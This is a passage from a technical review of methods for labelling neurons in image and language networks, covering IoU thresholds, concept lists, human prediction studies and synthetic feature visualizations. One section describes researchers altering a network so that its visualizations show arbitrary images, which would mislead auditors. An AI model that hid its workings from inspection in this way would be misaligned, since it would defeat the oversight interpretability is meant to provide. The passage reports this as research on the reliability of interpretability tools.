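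(I + a) / (U + b), which is higher than I / U whenever a / b > I / U.

So a lower-scoring formula is easier to improve. Suppose "fence" covers 15 pixels in the horse example, none of them on horses, and the unit is active on 3 of those pixels. Then a/b is 3/12, or 0.25. "Horse OR fence" scores slightly less than "horse" (0.36 against 0.37), but "saddle OR fence" scores slightly more than "saddle" (0.18 against 0.17).

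At the average single-concept score of 0.059, adding a concept raises the score if it brings in at least one active pixel for every 17 inactive ones. That is about eleven times the neuron's average rate of activation, so most concepts won't qualify. But with over a thousand candidates, many of them rare, some may qualify by chance. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, note that the highest achievable IoU would approach 1 if formulas could be arbitrarily long.

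Some formulas score well but are almost uninformative. Mu and Andreas also studied a language model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. The formula for unit 473 had an IoU of 0.59. It is true when the first sentence contains a noun and the second does not contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody". They marked this neuron as unclear.

They also found that longer formulas made the vision neurons look more specialised. With single-concept labels, 15 neurons shared the label "pool table", and only 42% of the labels in use belonged to just one neuron. That share rose to 97% when formulas could contain up to three concepts. The neurons may really be specialised, but with billions of possible formulas for 512 neurons, few will share one even if the extra concepts are noise.

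Mu and Andreas's experiments with edited images are better evidence for the formulas. One neuron that contributes to the prediction "clean room" also detects ice and igloos, according to its formula. When they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the network's prediction changed from "corridor" to "clean room". A formula that only fitted noise would be unlikely to predict this. But they show only a few such examples, and this one did not work on other networks.

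The list of concepts can also strongly influence a study's conclusions. For the language model, the list contained common words, parts of speech and measures of word overlap. The neurons with the highest IoU tended to be active when the model was less accurate (a correlation of −0.60), while in the vision network they tended to be active when it was more accurate (0.31). Mu and Andreas attribute this difference to the concepts they searched for. Rules about single words are too simple for judging whether one sentence follows from another, so a neuron that fits such a rule is probably relying on a shortcut. If the model also had neurons for subtler relations between sentences, this list could not have described them.

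### Beam search can miss the best formula

Beam search permanently discards a concept that scores badly by itself, even if it would have scored well in combination with others. To find out how often this matters, La Rosa and Gilpin wrote an algorithm that is guaranteed to find the highest-scoring formula. For each partial formula, it calculates the best IoU that any extension could reach, and drops the formula if another is certain to do better. They used formulas of up to three concepts and compared the results with a beam search that kept five candidates.

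With Broden, where concepts often overlap, the two methods disagreed for between 9% and 39% of neurons.

| Network | Neurons with a different formula | Mean IoU, beam search | Mean IoU, optimal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The mean IoUs cover only the neurons for which the formulas differed. For some of these neurons, the beam-search formula tied with the optimal one and differed only in how it connected the concepts. Without the ties, the shares are about 7%, 23% and 28%.

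Even formulas that tie can mislead a reader. For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", while the optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". The first formula implies that the neuron does not respond to ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset contains no ball pits in dining rooms, so there is no evidence for this.

In 73% to 93% of the disagreements, the formulas contained different concepts, although the average gain in IoU was only 0.002 to 0.004. The label therefore also depends on the search procedure, even when the network, images and concepts are fixed.

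"Optimal" here means only that no permitted formula scores higher. If "horse" is not on the list of concepts, an optimal search will find the best formula without it. The algorithm also builds formulas by adding one concept at a time, so it can't express "(white AND cat) OR (brown AND dog)" at any length. It took about 1.6 hours per neuron on Broden, compared with about two minutes for the faster beam searches.

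### When a model applies the list

Adding "horse" to an annotated dataset normally requires someone to mark every horse. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, avoid this by using a segmentation model that accepts any list of words and assigns each pixel to the word that seems to fit it best. The analyst can then use the resulting masks to search for formulas.

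They first kept the ADE20k images and concept list and replaced only the human annotations with the model's masks. At the neurons' highest activations, the two sets of explanations shared 56% of their concepts. The average IoU was similar, at 0.070 with human masks and 0.079 with the model's, so the switch looked harmless by that measure alone.

Some of the differences are harmless, such as "CD player" becoming "video player". Others are errors by the segmentation model, which often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. In about 19% of cases, the mismatched concepts rarely or never appeared in the same images, so they are hard to dismiss as two names for one object.

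The method's main attraction is that an analyst can add a missing concept to the list. One neuron had the label "trade name", with an IoU of 0.093, although it seemed to respond to shops and shop windows, which were not on the list. When the researchers added these concepts, the new formula included them and had a higher IoU. They argue that this kind of correction is safe because the user changes only the list, and an added concept that fits badly will not be chosen over the existing ones.

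This is mostly right, but adding a word can also change the scores of existing words. Within each group of concepts, the segmentation model assigns every pixel to a single word, so if "shop window" joins the group that contains "window" and "building", it takes pixels from both. The user also chooses the new words after looking at the neuron's activations, so some improvement in IoU on those same images is to be expected.

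A high score doesn't show that the list suits the network either. When the researchers probed a bird classifier with ADE20k's general photographs and concepts, the best matches included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.33, and "car", with 0.22. The neurons may be active on pool tables, but the bird photographs contain none. When the researchers used bird photographs and a list of bird species, parts and colours instead, the average relevance rating from 100 participants rose from 1.5 to 4.3 out of 5. But the participants were judging whether the concepts seemed useful for telling birds apart, and a concept can seem useful without being what the neuron detects.

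### Image-text models

CLIP-Dissect, which needs only unlabelled images and a list of words, avoids masks altogether. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, built it on CLIP, a model that turns images and text into vectors and whose training pulled the vectors of matching images and captions together. The method uses these vectors to find the concept that best fits the images on which the neuron is most active. The usual score is a refined version of

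log p(t | B) − λ log p(t)

where t is the concept, B is the set of the neuron's top images, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The first term is high if the concept fits all the top images. The second penalises concepts that also fit the top images of many other neurons in the layer.

Since the concept list is only a text file, Oikarinen and Weng could easily test its effect. They used the output neurons of an ImageNet classifier. Each of these neurons stands for one class, so its correct label is known. They kept the images fixed, changed the list, and measured how similar in meaning the chosen label was to the class name, with a score of 1 for a perfect match.

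| Concept list | Average similarity to the correct label |
|---|---|
| Broden's concepts | 0.42 |
| 3,000 common English words | 0.42 |
| 10,000 common English words | 0.47 |
| 20,000 common English words | 0.53 |
| The 1,000 ImageNet class names | 0.97 |

Choosing the right words helped far more than adding thousands of common ones. When it could choose from the class names, the method picked exactly the right one for 95% of neurons. But hidden neurons have no known correct labels, so the analyst can't tell whether a concept list is more like the one in the first row or the last.

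A method can also give a neuron the wrong name even when the right one is on the list. Oikarinen and Weng tested 267 output neurons of a scene classifier, all with correct names that appear in Broden. Using the same images and list, Network Dissection labeled 44% of them correctly and CLIP-Dissect labeled 58% correctly.

CLIP-Dissect can also identify concepts that appear in none of the probe images. It gave the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons using a set of images without dogs, and it correctly labelled a little blue heron neuron using pictures that included dolphins. This works because CLIP associates images with related words, but the same associations can produce false labels. One first-layer neuron got the label "zebra", although it was probably detecting stripes. Another got "underwater" when it was probably detecting blue, a mistake that human annotators also made.

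A concept's score can also depend on which other concepts are on the list. CLIP-Dissect divides each image's probability among all the concepts, so adding "pony" leaves less for "horse". In Network Dissection, adding a concept leaves the other scores unchanged.

### Captions and ontologies

MILAN, the captioning method whose descriptions changed so often under random noise, has no explicit list of concepts. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) had three people describe each of about 20,000 units from seven vision models, then trained a captioning model on the descriptions. The model proposes descriptions of the 15 images that activate a neuron most, and the method favours those that fit these images but would not fit just any neuron.

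The vocabulary is therefore whatever the model learned from those descriptions, and its gaps are harder to see than a word missing from a list. MILAN described brass instruments as "noodle dishes" for one neuron, and for another it wrote "similar color patterns" where people had written "sea life". Oikarinen and Weng noticed that a version trained only on descriptions from scene-classifying networks had particular trouble with concepts such as spiders.

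Even so, MILAN's descriptions were closer to human ones than those of the older methods. On a text-similarity measure, Hernandez and colleagues report scores of 0.31 to 0.38 for MILAN, 0.21 to 0.25 for Network Dissection and 0.01 to 0.03 for compositional explanations. The measure puts compositional explanations at a disadvantage because they are formulas, which don't read like sentences, but the scores suggest that a higher IoU doesn't bring a formula closer to what a person would write.

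Describe-and-Dissect, the method in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), adds cropped versions of the probe images to the probe set, generates captions for the images that activate the neuron most, and has a GPT language model summarise the captions into candidate concepts. An image generator then makes new pictures of each candidate, and the method chooses a candidate based on how strongly the pictures activate the neuron. This final check can reject a bad candidate, but it can't choose a concept that the captions and summary left out. It may also reject a correct candidate if the generator draws it badly.

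Concept induction widens the vocabulary with an ontology, a hierarchy that groups classes under broader ones. One version uses about 2 million classes from Wikipedia. The analyst divides the images into those that activate the neuron and those that don't, links the objects in them to the hierarchy, and searches for a class that covers the first group but not the second. If a neuron responds to ovens, fridges and dishwashers, the search can return "kitchen appliance" even if no annotator used the term.

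This only works if the hierarchy contains the right links. When La Rosa and Gilpin used WordNet, a widely used database of word meanings, to reconcile labels that differed only in wording, they found no suitable common class for "cushion" and "pillow". Ontologies also group things by meaning, so they are unlikely to have a class that groups cradles, buses and fire escapes by their vertical rails.

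### Does a concept have to be easy to learn?

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that many concepts should not be on the list. They trained linear classifiers to recognise Broden's concepts from the features of an image network. They scored each classifier on how well it ranked images with the concept above images without it, adjusting for how common the concept was. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts, compared with 37.5% for the scene classes they are supposed to explain. The medians were 2.3% for bird attributes and 65.9% for bird species.

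In one example, the class "bathroom" scored 43.3%. The five most important concepts in its explanation all scored lower, from "toilet" at 39.9% to "screen door" at 9.6%. The researchers find it implausible that a network recognises bathrooms by first recognising things that are harder to recognise. They call learnability a necessary condition for a correct explanation and recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class.

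This recommendation seems too strict. A network can combine several unreliable clues into a reliable answer. If five independent clues are each right 70% of the time, the majority will be right 84% of the time. A bathroom can therefore be easier to recognise than anything in it. The comparison also favours the classes, because their scores come from a network trained to recognise them, while the concepts' scores rely on features learned for another purpose.

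A weaker version of the condition does hold for neuron labels. If a single neuron reliably detects toilets, a linear classifier on the same layer can do so by using that neuron and ignoring the rest. So if no linear classifier on a layer can reliably detect toilets, no neuron in that layer can either.

But a low measured score doesn't prove that the information is missing. The classifier may have had too few examples, or the object may be too small to affect a judgement about the whole image. And "toilet" can be a correct label for a neuron that misses most toilets, as long as the things it does respond to are toilets. So low learnability is a good reason to check a label again, but not enough to reject it.

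### How many concepts can people handle?

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested how well people cope with long lists. They showed 125 participants photographs with explanations that used 8, 16 or 32 concepts, or with example images instead. The participants given concepts marked which ones were present in each photograph. Everyone then guessed which of four scene classes the network had predicted.

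| Concepts on offer | Share of the concepts present that participants recognised | Median time per image | Correct guesses of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |

Participants who saw only example images guessed correctly 60.0% of the time and took 11.6 seconds per image. Given how much individual results varied, the concepts therefore helped little, if at all. Haste may explain part of the drop in recognition, since participants spent about 2.2 seconds per concept with 8 concepts and 1.4 seconds with 32.

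The explanations in this study were weighted lists of concepts for whole scene classes, so the results don't directly measure how well people understand neuron labels. Someone who reads "horse" next to a neuron doesn't have to consider the other 1,196 concepts in Broden. But the people who annotate probe images do work from a long list, and they may also miss things, even if they are more careful than paid volunteers in a hurry. If an annotator overlooks a horse, the "horse" neuron's response to it counts as a mistake, which lowers the correct label's score.

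## Does the label depend on which activations are counted as high?

Network Dissection counts a neuron as active where its activation exceeds a threshold, usually set to select the top 0.5% of positions, and reports a matching concept only if the IoU exceeds a cut-off of 0.04. Raising the IoU cut-off can remove a neuron's label but can't replace it with a different one, because the concepts' scores stay the same. Changing the activation threshold changes the neuron's mask, which can change the scores and therefore which concept becomes the label.

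Suppose an analyst lowers the activation threshold in the horse example until the unit is active on 300 pixels instead of 50. Of these 300, 75 show a horse, 210 show grass and 15 show something else. The dataset still has 80 horse pixels and 400 grass pixels.

| Concept | IoU with 50 active pixels | IoU with 300 active pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 35/95 = 0.37 | 75/305 = 0.25 |
| Grass | 12/438 = 0.03 | 210/490 = 0.43 |

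The label changes from "horse" to "grass", even though the unit still responds more reliably to horses: it is now active on 94% of the horse pixels and only about half of the grass pixels. "Horse" scores lower because horses cover only 80 pixels. With 300 active pixels, its IoU can be at most 80/300, or 0.27. A looser threshold therefore favours concepts that cover more pixels.

Zhou and colleagues found much the same in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet when they varied the share of activations counted as high from 0.25% to 4%. With larger shares, more units got labels for colours and textures. At strict thresholds, one unit was selective for horses and another for paintings, but at loose thresholds "brown" was the best match for both.

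### Where the two numbers came from

Zhou and colleagues also use this result to argue for a strict threshold. They wanted to know which specific things a unit responds to, and a loose threshold obscures this by favouring labels for general properties such as colour. They found fewer objects with a threshold stricter than 0.5%. The argument supports counting only a small share of activations as high, but not 0.5% in particular. The labels are also weaker evidence that units detect specific objects, because the researchers chose a threshold that tends to produce such labels.

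Later researchers mostly kept the 0.5% figure. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) used it in *Net2Vec* to match the earlier work, and *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) reuses both thresholds. In May 2026, La Rosa and Gilpin still described 0.5% as the common choice. Bau's own team has been less consistent, trying no fixed share in 2018 and using 1% in 2020.

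The 2018 work, by Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, concerned generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce images instead of classifying them. For each pair of a unit and a concept, the group chose the threshold that maximised

I(active; present) / H(active, present)

Here I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether the unit is active reduces uncertainty about whether the concept is present. H is the joint entropy, the total uncertainty about both. The group chose these thresholds on a separate set of images, which makes them less likely to fit noise.

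This scores each concept at the threshold that suits it best, but the scores then describe different sets of activations. Suppose the horse example has 10,000 pixels and the analyst can choose only between the two thresholds in the table. "Horse" would get the strict threshold and score 0.37, while "grass" would get the loose one and score 0.43. The label would be "grass" even though most of the strongest activations are on horses.

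Researchers have given less justification for the IoU cut-off of 0.04. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls it surprisingly low and objects that Bau and colleagues did not explain it. They found that network rankings barely depend on the cut-off, but this doesn't justify it for individual labels.

Still, 0.04 is well above chance when the activation threshold is strict. If a unit is active on a share a of positions, a concept covers a share s, and the two are unrelated, the expected IoU is roughly

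as / (a + s − as)

The overlap score expected by chance can't exceed the fraction of positions counted as high, so it is at most 0.005 when the top 0.5% are counted. A score of 0.04 is at least eight times the chance score, although the best-scoring of more than a thousand concepts will be somewhat above average by luck.

With a loose activation threshold, an IoU cut-off of 0.04 does little to exclude unrelated concepts. If a unit is active on 20% of positions and an unrelated concept covers 20%, their expected IoU is 0.11. An analyst who changes the activation threshold should therefore reconsider the cut-off too. Bau's team kept the 0.04 cut-off when it went from counting the top 0.5% of activations as high to counting the top 1%. Before the change, a concept had to cover between 0.02% and 12.5% of positions to have any chance of passing. Afterwards, the range was 0.04% to 25%.

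### A formula for each range of activations

La Rosa and colleagues argue that any single high threshold gives only a partial view of a neuron. Their method, Clustered Compositional Explanations, gives each neuron several labels:

1. Collect all the neuron's non-zero activations over the probe dataset.
2. Sort them into five groups of similar values with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The lowest and highest values in a group mark the ends of a range.
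3. For each range, mark the pixels where the activation falls inside it.
4. Search for the formula of up to three concepts that has the highest IoU with the marked pixels.

The researchers preferred clustering to cutting the activations at fixed percentiles, because a fixed cut can split the activations for one concept, such as cars, between two ranges. They settled on five groups after finding that 10 or 15 mostly repeated the same labels. To make five searches per neuron practical, they estimated the best score each formula could reach and skipped those that couldn't score highest. This reduced the time for one search from about an hour to under two minutes.

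Because longer formulas can raise the IoU artificially, they recommend reading it together with five other measures:

- Activation coverage is the share of pixels in the range that show the labelled concept (35/50 in the original horse example).
- Detection accuracy is the share of the concept's pixels that fall in the range (35/80).
- Sample coverage is the share of images containing the concept in which the neuron's activation on it falls in the range at least somewhere.
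- Explanation coverage starts from the images with any activation in the range, and is the share of them in which some of that activation falls on the concept.
- Label masking compares the neuron's activations in the range before and after the analyst hides everything in the image except the concept.

Ordinary labels score poorly on these measures. For single-concept labels at the usual 0.5% threshold, in the last layer of a ResNet18 trained on scenes, average activation coverage was 14%, so on average 86% of a neuron's most active pixels lay outside the concept in its label. Average detection accuracy was 15%. Three-concept formulas at the same threshold did little better, with 15% coverage and 18% accuracy.

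The lowest of the five ranges had the highest average IoU, 0.27, but its labels were nearly useless. They were typically unions of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few appeared for many neurons. When the researchers tried untrained networks, every range got labels of this kind. They concluded that these are default labels, which the search returns when the activations are random, and they call the ranges that get them "unspecialized". The high IoU is not surprising, since a wide range and a union of common colours can overlap a great deal by chance.

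| Range in ResNet18 | Average IoU | Activation coverage | Detection accuracy | Unspecialized | Predictions changed when masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 54% | 34% | 93% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 49% | 18% | 37% | 12.9% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 33% | 16% | 1% | 12.3% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 25% | 15% | 0% | 11.6% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 22% | 18% | 0% | 13.8% |

A range seems to be unspecialized when its activations are close to zero. ResNet18's activations come from a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so the values near zero are the lowest ones. The group also tested a DenseNet161 layer without a ReLU, where activations can be negative and the values near zero fall in the middle. The middle range in that layer was unspecialized for 95% of neurons, and the lowest and highest ranges for only 5% each. Strongly negative activations can therefore match specific concepts too, and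 an analyst who looks only at the top 0.5% will miss these matches.

In ReLU networks, the researchers also describe "progressive specialization". Lower activations match general concepts such as buildings or sky, and higher ones match more specific objects. Neuron 455, for example, responds to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rises. Within an image, the regions with lower activations tend to surround the object that produces the higher ones.

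Part of this pattern may come from the procedure. The activation map of a late layer is a coarse grid, and enlarging it by interpolation creates a ring of intermediate values around every peak. If a neuron responded only to buses, the ring would fall on whatever usually surrounds a bus, and the search might return "road" for the middle range. It is hard to tell from the researchers' examples whether a neuron shows this effect or really responds to roads.

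### Larger masks or different meanings?

La Rosa and colleagues also varied the threshold directly for 100 neurons, taking the top 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of activations. Wider ranges produced more colour labels and fewer object labels. They then took the same percentages of the lowest activations.

Larger masks may simply favour larger concepts, as the horse example suggests. The researchers consider this explanation insufficient, partly because colours and objects have similar average areas but react in opposite ways. But average area may be the wrong measure, because IoU depends on how much of the whole dataset a concept covers. In Broden, the average colour appears in 59,250 images and the average object in 491.

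Their comparison of the top and bottom ranges is better evidence. The two ranges were the same size but produced different kinds of labels, so mask size can't be the whole explanation. They infer that neurons respond to different concepts at different levels of activation. But activations near zero are mostly unspecialized, so some of the difference may be between activations that match a concept and activations that match none.

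The researchers also inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged about 85% of them polysemantic when they considered all five ranges. Neuron 368, for instance, matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. Mu and Andreas had found 31% using only the highest activations. A large increase is expected, because five labels give five chances for an unrelated concept to appear. If each range independently had a 31% chance of producing one, 84% of neurons would count as polysemantic. The researchers call the judgements subjective and treat the numbers as only an indication.

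### Are the top activations enough?

It makes sense to start with the highest activations because they are rare, so whatever they have in common is more likely to be distinctive. Their rarity also makes them practical to inspect, since a person can look through 15 image patches but not 15,000. They also get specific labels, while activations near zero mostly get default ones. A high threshold can also produce a usable detector. In an image generator that Bau and colleagues studied in 2020, a cut-off on one unit's peak activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture contained a large window, compared with 50% for guessing.

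The top activations may also have the largest individual effects. To see which activations the network uses, La Rosa and colleagues masked one range at a time and counted how often the prediction changed. Masking any range, including the lowest, changed some predictions. They conclude that the full spectrum of activations affects the network's decisions, which seems right.

But the ranges probably contain very different numbers of activations, since low values are usually much more common after a ReLU. Masking only the top 0.5% changed 12.9% of predictions, the same as masking the whole second-lowest range. So a single strong activation probably matters much more than a single weak one, even though the weak ones matter a lot in total.

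The main argument against studying only a neuron's highest activations is that this range accounts for only a very small percentage of the neuron's causal effect, as Oikarinen and Weng (2024) report in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*. They also found that lower activations often come from very different inputs, which cannot be reliably predicted from the highest activations.

This can be consistent with the masking results, where masking the top 0.5% of activations changed about as many predictions as masking any other range. Counting changed predictions gives more weight to strong effects, because a weak effect rarely changes a prediction. Many small effects can therefore add up to most of a neuron's influence while changing few predictions.

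Strong activations can also make a neuron look more reliable than it is. Fong and Vedaldi chose the best single filter in AlexNet for each concept and scored it separately on each image containing the concept. For concepts such as "dog" and "train", many images scored zero, often because no activation reached the threshold. These failures are hard to see in Network Dissection's IoU, which adds up the intersections and unions across all images before dividing.

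Fong and Vedaldi take the zero scores as a sign that a single filter doesn't consistently respond strongly to its concept, but the threshold explains some of them. A filter could respond moderately to every dog and still score zero on most dog images, because only 0.5% of positions can count as active.

They recommend showing examples from the whole distribution, not just the best ones. For "dog" and "airplane", they ranked the images with non-zero scores and showed one from each tenth of the ranking. The regions highlighted using a single filter made sense only near the top, while those highlighted using a learned combination of filters were informative for most examples, even the lowest-ranked.

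A label based on a neuron's strongest activations can reasonably explain why the neuron responded strongly to a particular image, but it isn't a reliable guide to what the neuron contributes over thousands of ordinary images. Most of that contribution may come from weaker activations that the label doesn't cover.

These experiments all used image networks, and La Rosa and colleagues caution that other kinds of data may give different results. La Rosa and Gilpin still list applying compositional explanations to transformers, the architecture behind most language models, as future work.

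The steady word trends that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT allow a partial comparison with language. For those words, the pattern at the top of a neuron's range continues through the middle, unlike in the windmill and closet neuron. But the frequency of single words is a crude test of meaning, and few of the trends held in every corpus.

### Doing without a threshold

An analyst can avoid choosing a threshold by using a score computed directly from the activations, such as their correlation with the presence of a concept. This score uses all the data and reflects how strong each activation is, whereas a threshold treats a value just above it the same as one ten times higher.

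However, the label then depends on how much larger the strongest activations are than the middling ones. In the horse example with 10,000 pixels, suppose the activation is 10 on the 50 most active pixels, 2 on the next 250 and 0 elsewhere. The correlation is 0.62 for "horse" and 0.32 for "grass", so the neuron is labelled "horse". If the top value is 3 instead of 10, the correlations are 0.54 and 0.55, and the label changes to "grass", even though the same pixels are active in the same order. This may not be a defect, since a neuron that responds only slightly more to horses than to grass is arguably a poor horse detector.

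A single correlation also can't show that a neuron responds to different things at different levels. Whichever concept wins, the other disappears from the label. Oikarinen and Weng instead describe a neuron as a linear combination of concepts, and test the description by using it to predict activations on new images. In the example with a top value of 10, the best linear description is approximately

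activation ≈ 5.4 × horse + 1.3 × grass

where each concept is 1 if present and 0 if not. This keeps both concepts and shows that horses activate the neuron more. But the weights are averages, so the description predicts 5.4 for every horse pixel, although the true values are 10, 2 and 0.

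## Do different people, language models and methods read the same neuron alike?

Two readers can describe the same neuron differently without either making a mistake, because the probe inputs may fit both descriptions equally well. If every bird in the probe dataset is shown in flight, "bird" and "flying bird" apply to exactly the same images, so they get the same value on every matching score, whatever the neuron does. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence is compatible with more than one answer.

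More data would settle this disagreement. If the analyst adds pictures of perched birds and the neuron stays inactive on all of them, "flying bird" is right and "bird" is too broad. But the new pictures may lead to a disagreement that no amount of data can settle. Suppose the dataset now has 100 flying birds and 100 perched ones, and the neuron is active on 90 of the flying birds, 40 of the perched ones and nothing else.

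| Description | Share of active images that fit it | Share of fitting images that are active | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 130/130 = 100% | 130/200 = 65% | 130/200 = 0.65 |
| Flying bird | 90/130 = 69% | 90/100 = 90% | 90/140 = 0.64 |

Here both readers know all the facts, and the better description depends on what they want it for. "Bird" is better for working out what is in a picture from a high activation, because it is always right, while "flying bird" is better for predicting when the neuron will be active, because it gives 50 wrong predictions instead of 70. "Birds, especially in flight" would suit both uses, but it is longer.

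Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, give the example of a unit that responds to feathers. Its top images would probably show birds, so a reader could equally well name beaks, claws or blue sky. As with the carton neuron labelled "cat", the data that would show which reading is right may be hard to find.

### Can people predict what activates a neuron?

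People may describe a neuron in different words even when they understand it alike, so comparing their descriptions is a poor test of whether they agree. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked people to make predictions instead, using a standard design from psychophysics, the study of how people's judgements depend on what they perceive.

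In each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least, then had to choose which of two new photographs also activates it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The reference images were either photographs or feature visualizations, which are synthetic images that an algorithm makes from random noise by repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise (or lower) the unit's activation. All the units came from GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014.

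| Reference images | First experiment (10 participants, 45 units) | Second experiment (23 participants, 80 units) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 92% ± 2% | 91% ± 3% |
| Synthetic images | 82% ± 4% | 72% ± 4% |
| None | close to 50% | not tested |

The result without reference images is an important control because it shows that participants couldn't pick the right photograph from its appearance alone. Some trials also had an obvious answer, with one of the two photographs copied from the reference images, to check that participants were paying attention.

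The synthetic images helped, but less than photographs, which the group had included only as a simple baseline. This is surprising because synthetic images are supposed to isolate what the unit responds to. For the feather unit, they should show feathers without the rest of the bird.

In the second experiment, the ten people who were familiar with image networks did about as well as the thirteen who were not. Whether the researchers had picked the units at random or because they looked easy to interpret also made little difference. The number of reference images mattered more. With only one strongly activating image and no contrasting ones, accuracy fell to 73% for photographs and about 64% for synthetic images.

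If participants either know the answer or guess, 92% correct means they knew it in 84% of trials, and 82% correct means they knew it in 64%. These are good results, but they don't show that the participants would have given the units the same labels. If all the strongly activating photographs show birds against the sky, someone looking for birds and someone looking for blue backgrounds will both choose correctly. A participant may also match the pictures by their general appearance, with no concept in mind. Borowski and colleagues admit that when they looked at individual units, they were often surprised that people had found the right image.

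People's opinions varied much more than their accuracy. All participants saw the synthetic images for the same three units and rated how intuitively these images explained a set of strongly activating photographs, from −100 to +100. The average rating was close to neutral, but individual ratings differed widely, even though the researchers had chosen these units because they were easy to interpret.

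### Less extreme images

Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on a much larger scale, with more than 1,900 online workers and 767 units from nine image networks. At least 30 people judged each unit. The researchers accepted only workers with a record of reliable work, and excluded anyone who failed the practice trials, got more than one of five obvious trials wrong, or finished implausibly fast. Of about 133,000 answers, 76,000 passed these checks. The results therefore describe attentive readers, and casual readers would probably do worse.

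With photographs as references, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for all nine networks. Newer and larger networks were no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the two most recent designs were slightly harder. But the largest network had 89 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

For two of the networks, the researchers then made the task harder by keeping the same reference images but taking the two photographs from less extreme parts of the unit's range. When the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top, accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references and nearly to chance with synthetic images. It fell further when the photographs came from the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that people understood well in the easy task were not necessarily easy to understand in the harder ones.

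The first step, which the researchers describe as making the task only slightly harder, is larger than it sounds. They drew the images from a collection of more than a million, so over ten thousand images activate the unit more strongly than one at the 99th percentile does. In the easy task, the photographs came from the top few hundred. The 99th percentile is still a high activation, though.

The harder task may be unfair, because a unit may respond to different things at different levels of activation, which would make the top images irrelevant to the rest. The researchers reply that each unit's activations form a single smooth distribution, with no separate cluster at the top. This is only weak evidence that the meaning stays the same. La Rosa and colleagues found neurons that match windmills at one level and closets at another, and such a neuron could still have a smooth distribution.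 Either way, people who have seen only the top images can't say much about how the unit behaves at other levels.

For almost all the networks, people using photographs were right more often when they felt confident. With synthetic feature visualizations, this was true for at most two networks, so people have little reason to trust their confidence when they find one convincing.

### Synthetic images that mislead

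A visualization can also mislead a reader who interprets it correctly. In *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023), researchers altered a network to process synthetic images differently from photographs. This let them make a unit's visualization show whatever they liked, including the Mona Lisa, while the unit responded to photographs as before. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another technique, they made the visualizations of all 512 units in one layer of a different network nearly identical, without reducing its accuracy.

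Someone has to build such a network on purpose, so this matters mainly to auditors who examine other people's models. The group also tested an unaltered GoogLeNet to see if something similar happens in ordinary networks. They used the units in its last layer, which each stand for one class, such as "cat". If the synthetic image for "cat" shows what the network responds to in photographs of cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as those photographs do.

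The group compared the network's activations for synthetic images with its activations for photographs of the same class. They used a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The synthetic images scored close to 0 over the first two thirds of the network, where the activations for cat photographs resembled those for the synthetic cat no more than they resembled those for pizzas or airplanes. The similarity rose only in the last third.

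Synthetic images shouldn't be expected to score perfectly. Photographs of cats often share sofas, lawns and lighting, which a good synthetic image should leave out. Early layers also respond to fine textures, which tend to look unnatural in synthetic images. But scores are also low in the middle layers, where units are thought to respond to parts of objects. If a synthetic image of a cat doesn't activate the units for parts of cats, it is a doubtful explanation of how the network recognises cats.

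Geirhos and colleagues also prove that synthetic images can't be reliable in general. Suppose a reader knows exactly which input gives a unit its highest activation, f_max, and which gives the lowest, f_min. Without looking at any pictures, the reader can always predict the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, for every input, and will never be wrong by more than

(f_max − f_min)/2

By the theorem, if the reader knows only that the unit belongs to a neural network, no way of using the two extreme images guarantees a smaller error. For any such unit, another unit has the same extreme images and values but behaves so differently on other images that the reader must be badly wrong about at least one of the two. No method can even guarantee that the reader will be able to tell whether an activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum.

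The theorem shows underdetermination in its most general form, but it concerns what can be guaranteed, not what usually happens. Borowski's participants chose correctly in 72% to 82% of trials using synthetic images, so trained networks are evidently not the worst case. But those trials used only the most extreme photographs. At the 99th percentile, synthetic images barely helped, which looks much closer to the worst case the theorem allows.

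### Language models as readers

People are too slow to describe every neuron in a large language model. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe and score the neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run about 60,000 short text excerpts, each 64 tokens long, through GPT-2 XL and record the neuron's activation on every token. A token is a word or part of a word.
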